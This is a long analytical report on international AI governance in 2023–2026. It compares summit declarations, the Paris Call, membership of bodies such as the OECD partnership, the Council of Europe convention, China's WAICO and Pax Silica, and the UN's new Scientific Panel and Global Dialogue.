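AI companies made promises of their own in New Delhi, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers had neglected. Better testing would be useful to countries without a large model, since a system that is safe in English may behave differently in Amharic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

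### The Paris Call of November 2026

A much smaller group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The meeting was not part of the AI summit series and has no connection with the 2025 Paris statement.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first countries to sign the Paris call for AI safety and security. Ten companies signed with them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Four research and civil society groups also signed. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

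Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian page had described the declaration as open to new endorsements, so these three probably joined within hours. But the Dutch list has only nine companies, because it omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, and neither government explains why. The safest description of the original signatories is six countries and ten companies, and the best current count of countries is nine.

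The wording also differs slightly between the versions that signatories published. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification, which means checking that others have kept their promises. This difference is odd because verification matters a lot in any agreement on AI.

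The signatories were concerned that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that developers would lose control of a model. They promised to create a common framework for evaluating models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments also promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised to be able to shut down any model they control, even during training or internal use.

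Other promises were weaker. Developers would support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories would explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents might help. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

The companies' signatures may matter more than most of the governments'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the three best models on recent capability indexes, and two of the three signed. A promise from OpenAI covers models that people use worldwide, while the governments of Bahrain and Norway have no developer on the list of builders to supervise. But a company's promise is easier to withdraw than a law, and the US government has the most direct authority over OpenAI and Anthropic.

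### Whether wider support meant weaker content

The texts with the most signatories contain the least about severe risks, possibly because governments weakened them to win wider support.

| Text | Countries | Severe risks | Testing | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Possible catastrophic harm, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Developers responsible for testing | Joint research and another meeting in 2024 |
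| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | Only a general reference to risks | Cooperation between safety institutes | A network of institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Chemical and biological weapons; escape from human oversight | Outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks | Proposals on thresholds, intended before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | Mainly information integrity and market concentration | No new tests | An observatory on energy use |
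| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | None | Shared benchmarks, for voluntary use | Voluntary platforms and guides |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 at first, probably 9 now | Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | A common framework, with no deadline |

The declarations contained less on severe risks after the two largest increases in the number of signatories, from 27 to 58 countries and from 58 to 90. This pattern does not hold for the smaller groups. Ten close allies signed a vaguer text in Seoul than 27 ministers did a day later, and the Paris Call has the fewest countries but sets no limits. Small groups seem to find it easier to name the dangers, but no group has yet agreed on what level of risk is too high.

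Poorer countries don't seem to have weakened the texts. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, and all but Brazil signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Twenty-six of the 28 Bletchley signatories also signed the later New Delhi declaration, which lacks such strong language.

The number of signatures at Bletchley Park also depended on the guest list. Britain invited only a small group of countries, so nobody knows whether 90 would have signed that declaration if invited. Many might have, since signing would have committed them to very little. The duty to test fell on developers, and most countries had no such developers.

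Politics and the choice of host explain the decline at least as well. Donald Trump returned to the American presidency three weeks before the Paris summit, and his government was openly hostile to AI regulation. France made safety one topic among five, and India built its summit around development and access. The United States would probably not have signed an Indian draft with thresholds for severe risk, even if the other 89 countries had supported it. Six texts, all written within three years, are too few to separate these causes properly.

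### Signing without drafting, and attending without signing

A signature doesn't show that a government helped write the text. The EU's member states received a revised draft of the New Delhi Declaration on 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), still had the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" in its list of endorsing countries, but was otherwise nearly identical to the final version. Most of the later changes corrected spelling or grammar.

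By the time leaders arrived in New Delhi, their main choice was whether to sign the declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed after it was public, when they could no longer change the text. Each counts as one of the 90 signatories, as does India, which ran the negotiations.

Some governments took part without signing. China joined the ministers' discussion in Seoul but did not sign the statement. Vance spoke in Paris and Bessent took part in the meeting on the Paris Call, but the United States signed neither text.

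The reason for a missing signature is often unknown. The official list doesn't show whether Nigeria objected to the New Delhi text, lacked the time to approve it or never considered it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala were not on the list on 21 February and could have been mistaken for countries that had refused, but all three had signed by 24 February.

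## Who belongs to the standing bodies and the United Nations forum

Members of a standing body keep meeting, so they are more likely to have a say when governments revise the rules than countries that only sign a summit declaration. In 2024, 118 of the UN's 193 member states took part in none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN. By late 2026 that number had fallen to 90 at most. Most of the fall came from the New Delhi summit and a new organisation that China founded in Shanghai, and very little came from the bodies run by rich democracies.

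### How the UN's advisers counted

The figure of 118 comes from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a group of experts who had advised Secretary-General António Guterres since October 2023. They looked at seven documents or processes that governments from more than one region had joined:

- the OECD's AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
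- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

The advisers then counted how many of the seven each country was party to. Being a party usually meant that the country's government had endorsed the text. A country didn't count as a party just because the European Union or the African Union had taken part.

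Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven AI governance initiatives. Another 68 countries were party to some but not all of the initiatives, including 44 that were party to only one or two. The remaining 118 countries were party to none.

| UN regional group | States | Party to none | Party to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 29 | 0 | 29 |
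| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 10 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 6 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 75 |

Only 24 of the 141 states in Africa, Asia and Latin America had joined anything. The membership lists include six from Africa (Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa), eight from Latin America (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay) and ten from Asia (China, Cyprus, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates). Cyprus is counted in Asia because it belongs to the UN's Asian group. Belarus was the only Eastern European country that had joined nothing.

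All 19 countries on the list of builders were party to at least one of the seven initiatives. Of the 174 countries without a large model, 56 (about a third) were party to at least one, and the other 118 were party to none.

### What the two numbers leave out

Only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives in the sample. This finding means very little, because only G7 members could join the G7 ministers' statement, which limited the count to seven. Without that statement, the count would have been nine, because two other countries (apparently Australia and Türkiye) were party to the other six initiatives.

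The figure of 118 is more informative, but it depends on leaving out the UN's own work. The advisers excluded the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the UN's education and culture agency UNESCO adopted in 2021, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so almost every country would have been party to at least one agreement if the sample had included them. Most of the 118 countries had agreed to something about AI, even though they belonged to none of the groups in the sample.

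The rule about regional organisations also greatly affects the length of the list. The African Union Commission signed the Paris statement in 2025. If that signature counted for every African state, 48 countries would leave the list and 70 would remain. The advisers' stricter rule seems right, because the Commission's signature doesn't show that any particular government took a position.

A country outside all seven initiatives may still have an AI policy at home. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from Brazil's Igarapé Institute, counted 734 AI policies and other initiatives in 78 countries and regional organisations. The global South produced 20% of them in 2017 and 38% in 2024. Only 15 were in sub-Saharan Africa, which is also the region with the most countries outside the seven initiatives.

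The advisers counted 118 countries that had stayed outside. One report gives the same number for countries attending the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the match is a coincidence.

### The OECD, the G7 and the safety institutes

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI, which started work in 2020 and had 28 member countries, plus the EU, by 2024. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI programme, which raised the number of member countries to 44. These were all 38 OECD members and six countries from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

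None of the 16 countries that gained membership through the merger were among the 118, because every OECD member had already endorsed the OECD's AI Principles.

The OECD admits a new member only if all existing members agree, and the process usually takes years. A government can endorse the AI Principles without joining, as Egypt, Peru and Saudi Arabia have done. Egypt's endorsement is the only reason it was one of the 75 countries with some part in AI governance.

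The G7 also involves countries outside its membership. In 2023 its members began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Japan launched a "friends group" for other supporters in May 2024, with 49 countries and regions, and it had more than 50 a year later. Most are rich countries that belong to the OECD or the EU, but a few Southeast Asian countries from the 118 joined too. The advisers' count missed them because it used only the G7 ministers' own statement. Friends can support the code, which the G7 wrote before the group existed, and discuss how to apply it.

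The smallest of these groups is the network of AI safety institutes that leaders proposed in Seoul. Nine countries and the EU founded it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". It still had the same ten members.

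All of the nine countries except Kenya had also been in Rishi Sunak's closed meeting on model testing at Bletchley Park. Germany and Italy were in that meeting but not in the network. The network does technical work, such as designing tests together, so a new member needs a public institute that can do it. That condition is reasonable, but it rules out most countries for now.

The advisers expected openness of this kind to achieve little, and two years later they look mostly right. In a footnote on the OECD's principles, the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's convention, they accepted that outside countries could sign up to all three, but doubted that enough would join fast enough to keep pace with AI.

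### The Council of Europe's convention

The convention is the only treaty in the sample. Twenty states and the EU had signed it by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Nine of the states signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024, and Albania signed most recently, in June 2026. Fifteen of the twenty states belong to the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

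None of the 20 came from the 118, since all of them had helped draft the convention. This was almost inevitable under the convention's rules. A country that is outside the Council of Europe and didn't help draft the convention can join only after it is in force, and only if it receives an invitation that every existing party agrees to. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* relayed a broader statement from the Council of Europe, that any country could join in future if it committed to comply.

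The convention could take a long time to come into force. It takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU, which isn't a member state, ratified it in May 2026, but no other signatory had done so by October 2026. The convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

Seven of the 19 builder countries have signed for themselves: Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five more (Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany and Poland) are in the EU. The other seven (China, Russia, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) have not signed and are not in the EU.

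Even if all the signatories ratified the convention, its effect on developers would vary, because each party can either apply the obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from companies in another way. Norway has chosen to apply them directly. The EU says it will use its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". These choices matter a lot because companies build nearly all of the largest models. The United States, home to most of those companies, has made no declaration. The Biden administration signed the convention four months before leaving office, and President Trump's government has shown no interest in ratifying it.

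### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has grown much faster. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 as a forum where every country could have a seat regardless of its wealth, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is independent of the UN.

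Ten of the founders are African and 12 are Asian, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). The others include Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela in Latin America, and Belarus, Russia and Serbia in Europe. The broadcaster TV BRICS also names Ethiopia, South Africa, Malaysia and Oman. The Central Asian countries Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan are members, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

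Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). Added to the ministry's original 29, they make 37. By November the official total was 38 (China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026)). Either one more country had signed, or the original 29 didn't include China.

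China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, and the ministry described China as taking the lead in ratifying it. China was the first to ratify the agreement, and the EU was the first to ratify the Council of Europe's convention. Most other signatories of each treaty have not yet ratified it.

WAICO's planned work includes harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. China has also promised to focus on practical cooperation and training in the global South. This could appeal to governments that have no AI developers to regulate but want help using AI. Analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries that don't fit into Western frameworks, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

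The membership supports that description. Nineteen of the known members were among the 118 countries that had joined nothing by 2024. Of the 13 African members, at most six could have been party to anything then, so at least 22 members in total come from the 118. China and Russia are the only known members on the list of builders. India stayed out, as Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports, even though it often presents itself as a leader of the global South.

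Contributors to a discussion published by CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, saw the new body as a cause for concern. One called Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe, because a European state had publicly backed China's alternative to AI rules based on human rights, but thought China's bid for leadership was still more aspiration than impact.

Some countries that have joined WAICO also take part in Western-led groups. Brazil and Serbia are in the Global Partnership on AI, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's convention. Joining both sides' bodies requires little of a small country and leaves it free to work with either side.

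### Pax Silica

The United States has meanwhile formed its own group, Pax Silica, around the AI supply chain. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and Stanford HAI describes it as an initiative for cooperation on chips, data infrastructure and AI hardware. Early participants included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, and India signed in February, during the New Delhi summit.

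The United States decides which countries to invite, and it has mostly chosen those with something the supply chain needs, such as chip factories, engineers or money. Eight of the ten countries named here, including the United States, are on the list of builders. Of the ten, only Qatar is among the 118.

Pax Silica's members are discussing who can buy advanced chips and who can be trusted with them. It is only partly a governance forum, since they aren't trying to agree on how developers should test models. But it could affect a country's chances of building a large model more than any declaration on safety. Countries outside the group have no part in the discussion about chips.

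| Body | Members | Who can join | Members from the 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries after the 2024 merger | OECD members, and others that the members accept | None |
| Hiroshima friends group | More than 50 countries and regions | Governments that support the G7's process | A few in Southeast Asia |
| Network of AI safety institutes (renamed in 2025) | 9 countries and the EU | Governments with a suitable institute, if the members agree | None |
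| Council of Europe's convention | 20 states and the EU have signed | Council of Europe members and states that helped draft it; others by invitation once it is in force | None |
| WAICO | 38 countries | Any willing government, according to China | At least 22 |
| Pax Silica | At least 10 countries | Countries that the United States invites | At least 1 |

### How many countries are still outside

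The advisers included two summit declarations in their sample, so a fair recount has to include the New Delhi Declaration as well as the new bodies. The declaration covers more of the 118 countries than anything else except perhaps WAICO.

Twelve African states signed in New Delhi. At least eight of them were new, because only six African states had been party to anything in 2024, and two of those, Nigeria and South Africa, didn't sign. At least six of the 13 signatories in Latin America and the Caribbean were also new, because only eight countries there had been party to anything, and one of them, Argentina, didn't sign.

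In Asia, 11 of WAICO's known members had not joined any earlier agreement. Bangladesh, which signed in New Delhi, and Qatar, which joined Pax Silica, bring the total to 13. Belarus, the only Eastern European country that had not joined any earlier agreement, is now a founding member of WAICO.

| UN regional group | Party to none in 2024 | Have joined something since (at least) | Still party to none (at most) |
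|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 6 | 19 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 13 | 31 |
| Africa | 48 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 118 | 28 | 90 |

The true number is probably well below 90. For instance, the table assumes that all of WAICO's new African members also signed in New Delhi, because this is possible and gives the smallest total. If half of them didn't sign, three or four more African countries would come off the list.

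The recount also overstates participation because it counts every kind equally. Countries that signed the New Delhi Declaration agreed to take note of some voluntary projects, while governments that helped draft the Council of Europe's convention spent two years negotiating legal obligations. WAICO has barely started work. At least 28 countries have joined a body or an agreement, but most of what they joined is new, weak or both.

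Africa has by far the largest gap in participation. As many as 40 of its 54 states may still take part in no AI governance forum outside the UN, compared with none of the 52 states in Europe and its partner countries.

### How the UN chose its Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for all UN members in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes a yearly report on what researchers know about AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss that report and compare their policies. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI.

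The same advisers who had counted the 118 countries made the proposal. According to Lennon's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, all member states endorsed the resolution. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told Lennon that all 193 countries would be able to take part for the first time.

The Assembly didn't adopt all of the advisers' recommendations. The advisers had wanted governments to meet twice a year, once mainly on opportunities and once mainly on risks. They also proposed that the scientists publish a short digest every three months and extra reports when a new risk emerged. With only one meeting a year, governments could wait many months to discuss a sudden jump in what AI can do.

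The United Nations (2026) reports that it selected the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. Anyone with suitable expertise could apply through an open call. The Secretary-General then proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. Members serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, are the co-chairs.

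The resolution also calls for regional and gender balance. No more than two members may have the same nationality, so the 40 members must come from at least 20 countries. The United States and China can hold at most four seats between them, or 10%, although their developers built 80 of the world's 95 notable models in 2025.

When the Assembly voted on the 40 names for the Panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members didn't vote. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach and said that governing AI was not the UN's job.

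The same American administration had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. A government can avoid a public defeat by staying silent, so "unanimous" support for a UN body may be weaker than it sounds. But when the United States forced a vote, only one other country sided with it, and the Panel started work anyway.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it. Neither country is on the list of builders, and El Salvador was one of the 118 countries that had been party to none of the initiatives. By contrast, nearly all past and future hosts of the AI summits have a large model of their own.

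Governments, companies and other groups had sent more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of preparation, and every UN regional group was represented. The programme had four themes: AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The Scientific Panel was due to present a preliminary report on the opening day.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations. The co-chairs put the total at more than 3,000 participants. These figures come from their summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

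*The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher numbers for the Dialogue, with more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Neither source explains the difference. The EU's article covers a week in which Geneva also hosted the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society, so its figures may include people who came for those events. The co-chairs' figure of 163 delegations is better because they ran the meeting and gave an exact number.

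If all 163 were UN members, 30 member states were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 sent a delegation. None of the 118 had been at Bletchley Park. Measured by attendance, the UN opened the discussion to more new countries in two days than all the clubs had in two years. Attendance doesn't show that a country influenced anything, however.

The United States also attended the Dialogue, despite its vote against the Panel. TNW reports that the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle new discoveries, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

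The meeting ended with a summary from the co-chairs, so governments had no declaration to sign or reject. In it, the co-chairs call for more investment in computing power, data and skills in developing countries, and say these countries should be able to develop and govern AI as well as use it. The summary shows which themes came up most often but binds nobody, which may be one reason so many governments were willing to come.

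### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

None of the existing bodies could easily provide this. The Dialogue includes everyone but has no power to check on developers. The safety institutes have the technical skills, but only nine countries and the EU belong to their network. The Council of Europe's convention will be binding once it is in force, but it leaves out China, and WAICO leaves out the United States.

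The timetable is also tight. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, and the Geneva summit follows in June. No other large meeting where governments could discuss a draft is scheduled before the deadline. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so the proposal will depend on whether his successor wants to pursue it.

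## Whether newly included countries influence the outcome

Countries that joined the AI talks late have changed the wording of some UN texts, and a few have chaired important meetings. They have been much less successful at getting money or firm follow-up, and there is little sign that they have changed what AI developers do.

Governments seldom publish who proposed which sentence, so some of the best evidence comes from comparing successive drafts of the same text.

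### How a UN resolution changed between drafts

Governments negotiated for eight months before the General Assembly adopted the resolution that created the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77 and China (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries (Group of 77, 2025).

The United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), dated 4 June, listed "capacity gaps" as a topic for the Dialogue but gave no further detail. On 17 June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the G77 would not support the draft. The coalition wanted arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

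A week later the United Nations published a new draft. The Dialogue would now discuss how to give developing countries access to AI applications and build up their high-performance computing and related skills. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* also lists open-source software, open data and open AI models as new topics. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), includes all of these topics.

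| Item | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | Final text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries' needs | "Capacity gaps" | Access to applications, computing capacity, skills | Same | Same |
| Open software, data and models | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Governments' nominations to the Panel | Due consideration | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Negotiated result | A chapter in a later UN review | A resolution on AI governance | A declaration | "Common understandings" |
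| Secretariat funding | Existing resources | Existing resources | Existing resources | Existing resources |

The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the G77's refusal helped bring in the wording on computing and skills. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the 4 June draft was less detailed than earlier ones, so the negotiators may have been restoring something they had cut. China also negotiates alongside the G77, and had its own reason to want open models on the agenda, since its companies lead in them. The drafts don't show how much of the change came from China and how much from countries without a large model.

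The G77 was less successful with other requests. It wanted the Dialogue to have a clear outcome, and the June draft provided for a resolution on AI governance. According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the main change in the July draft was to replace that resolution with a declaration. By August, the declaration had also been removed. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". The G77 also wanted the two bodies to be permanent, but the General Assembly will decide later whether they continue.

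The coalition was no more successful in securing funding. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries run together, reports in *Global Digital Compact* (2025) that financing was a key point throughout the negotiations on the Compact, the 2024 agreement that first called for the two bodies. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* reports that a proposed global fund for AI drew interest but also questions about its cost and what it would add. In July 2026 the South Centre was still asking for financing and measurable progress.

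Some of what the G77 wanted would have reduced civil society's role. An earlier draft had proposed an independent committee to help choose the Panel's members, which would have weakened governments' control. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, wanted a broader role for outsiders and complained that the G77's position allowed them little involvement. Including more governments in a forum therefore doesn't necessarily give their citizens more influence.

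### Who chairs and who drafts

The final resolution requires each Dialogue to have two co-chairs, at least one from a developing country, who choose its main topics and write its summary. At the first Dialogue, the ambassador of El Salvador, one of the 118 countries outside the earlier initiatives, shared both jobs equally with the other co-chair. The summary's calls for investment in developing countries were similar to what the G77 had wanted.

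It is unusual for newly included countries to influence the outcome. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) examines how governments reach agreements on AI, using public documents, observation of UN and other meetings, and anonymous interviews with officials. Companies, experts and campaigners often contribute early on, but governments set the agenda and negotiate the final text. The host can have a particularly large role. For example, about 80 countries sent delegations to a separate series of summits on military AI, but the Netherlands, which hosted the first one, had prepared and negotiated the joint text before it opened.

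Even a country that chairs negotiations may have to accommodate a more powerful one. South Korea chaired the talks on the OECD's AI Principles, and Natorski reports that the chair steered them towards terms the United States could accept. During the Council of Europe's negotiations, the United States did not want its positions made public, so the governments held the most sensitive talks without outside observers.

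*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating the treaty. Five were Latin American, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

A country can take part in negotiations and still dislike the result. Of the five Latin American states that helped write the treaty, only Uruguay had signed it by October 2026.

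Surasky (2025), in *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, tried to identify which countries are active in UN debates on AI. Surasky scored all 193 member states on their role in two resolutions, one on AI for sustainable development and one on military AI. A country earned 1 point for presenting a draft, 0.5 for co-sponsoring it and 0.25 for adding its name at adoption. Surasky then trained simple machine-learning models to separate the active countries from the rest.

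The best model classified 77.6% of countries correctly. It relied mostly on each country's levels of digitalisation, democracy, rule of law and AI readiness. Belonging to a group such as the G20 made little difference. A model that used only countries' trade with the United States, China and the EU classified 62% correctly.

These results are suggestive at best. Surasky published them on a personal blog without giving the share of countries that were active. If three-quarters were inactive, a model that predicted every country would be inactive would be right 75% of the time. Co-sponsoring a resolution also shows support more than influence, since a government can add its name without having changed the text.

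### What participants reported from New Delhi and Geneva

Most accounts of the meetings come from people who wanted a bigger role in them. They are reliable sources on who was excluded, but they may underestimate what governments achieved in private.

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but seldom let them help set the agenda or make decisions. India set up working groups and accredited events before the New Delhi summit, but excluded civil society on the leaders' day. Hickok and colleagues conclude that the organisers gave these groups a place without negotiating the terms with them.

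The summit series has no permanent secretariat, and nobody formally checks whether governments keep their promises, so any influence is fragile. India moved the agenda towards access to computing and locally useful AI, but Switzerland can change it again.

African governments had a limited role at the New Delhi summit. Nalwoga reports in *India AI Impact Summit* that only two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from four other countries. Rwanda did co-chair the working group on human capital. It may well have influenced the summit's guide to training workers, although being co-chair doesn't show which proposals were Rwanda's.

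Nalwoga counted only 11 African countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and the official list now has 12. Nalwoga suspects that the number is low because the organisers hadn't consulted African countries enough or because the agenda didn't match their priorities. The wider endorsement of an African declaration supports this. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali in April 2025. Okolo and Raji argue that countries should help create agreements from the start, since they have little say if they are only invited to the sidelines or asked to sign a finished text.

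The UN Dialogue seems to have taken input from a wider range of people. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, found that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, which they call striking. This share is roughly what equal participation by country would produce, since 108 of the 193 UN members (56%) are in those two regional groups, but it is still a big change for AI governance.

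Outsiders cannot easily tell what happened to those suggestions. Aneja and Gupta say it is unclear how far the organisers will use them. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting straight after the Dialogue asked for more openness about how its agenda and inputs are shaped.

Companies have less trouble being heard than newly included countries do. Alanoca and Okolo report that almost half the speakers at the 2025 AI for Good summit in Geneva came from technology companies.

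### Money, staff and time

A government that wants to influence an AI agreement has to keep sending people who understand the subject. Nalwoga says African governments lack the money to attend global policy meetings consistently, and that they coordinate poorly with companies and civil society at home.

The UN has done little to lower the cost. The General Assembly only encouraged voluntary contributions towards travel from developing countries. The UN's digital office, which is central to organising the Dialogue and supporting the Panel, has also had money problems. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* reports that the office had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding.

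The number of separate processes puts small delegations at a further disadvantage. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 by November 2025. Many of these are national, but a diplomat who also covers trade, health and climate can't follow even the main international ones.

Governments without an AI policy may also have no clear position to defend. Okolo and Raji found no standalone AI governance framework in any of the Pacific island countries they studied. Fiji plans to have one by 2027, and Papua New Guinea was working on one in 2025. These governments have put most of their effort into broader digital services.

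Some remedies need few resources. Camelli and de Mooij recommend regional consultations, online attendance, written submissions and explicit targets for regional balance. The Dialogue's co-chairs held online consultations and took written submissions before the first meeting. Countries can also share negotiators, as the G77 did by relying on Kenya, but a small country then has to persuade its own coalition before it can persuade other countries.

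Visa rules and the high price of a week in Geneva are harder to avoid. Online attendance helps with formal sessions, but much less with the corridor conversations where delegates often settle the wording.

### Whether to start with a small group

Some researchers think the few states that can build the most advanced models should agree on rules first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make an unusually detailed case for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if built with today's methods.

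Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. It would be open to as many countries as possible, but the first members of the council in charge would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that the council could respond faster if few parties had to agree to each change. Other powerful states might join the council later.

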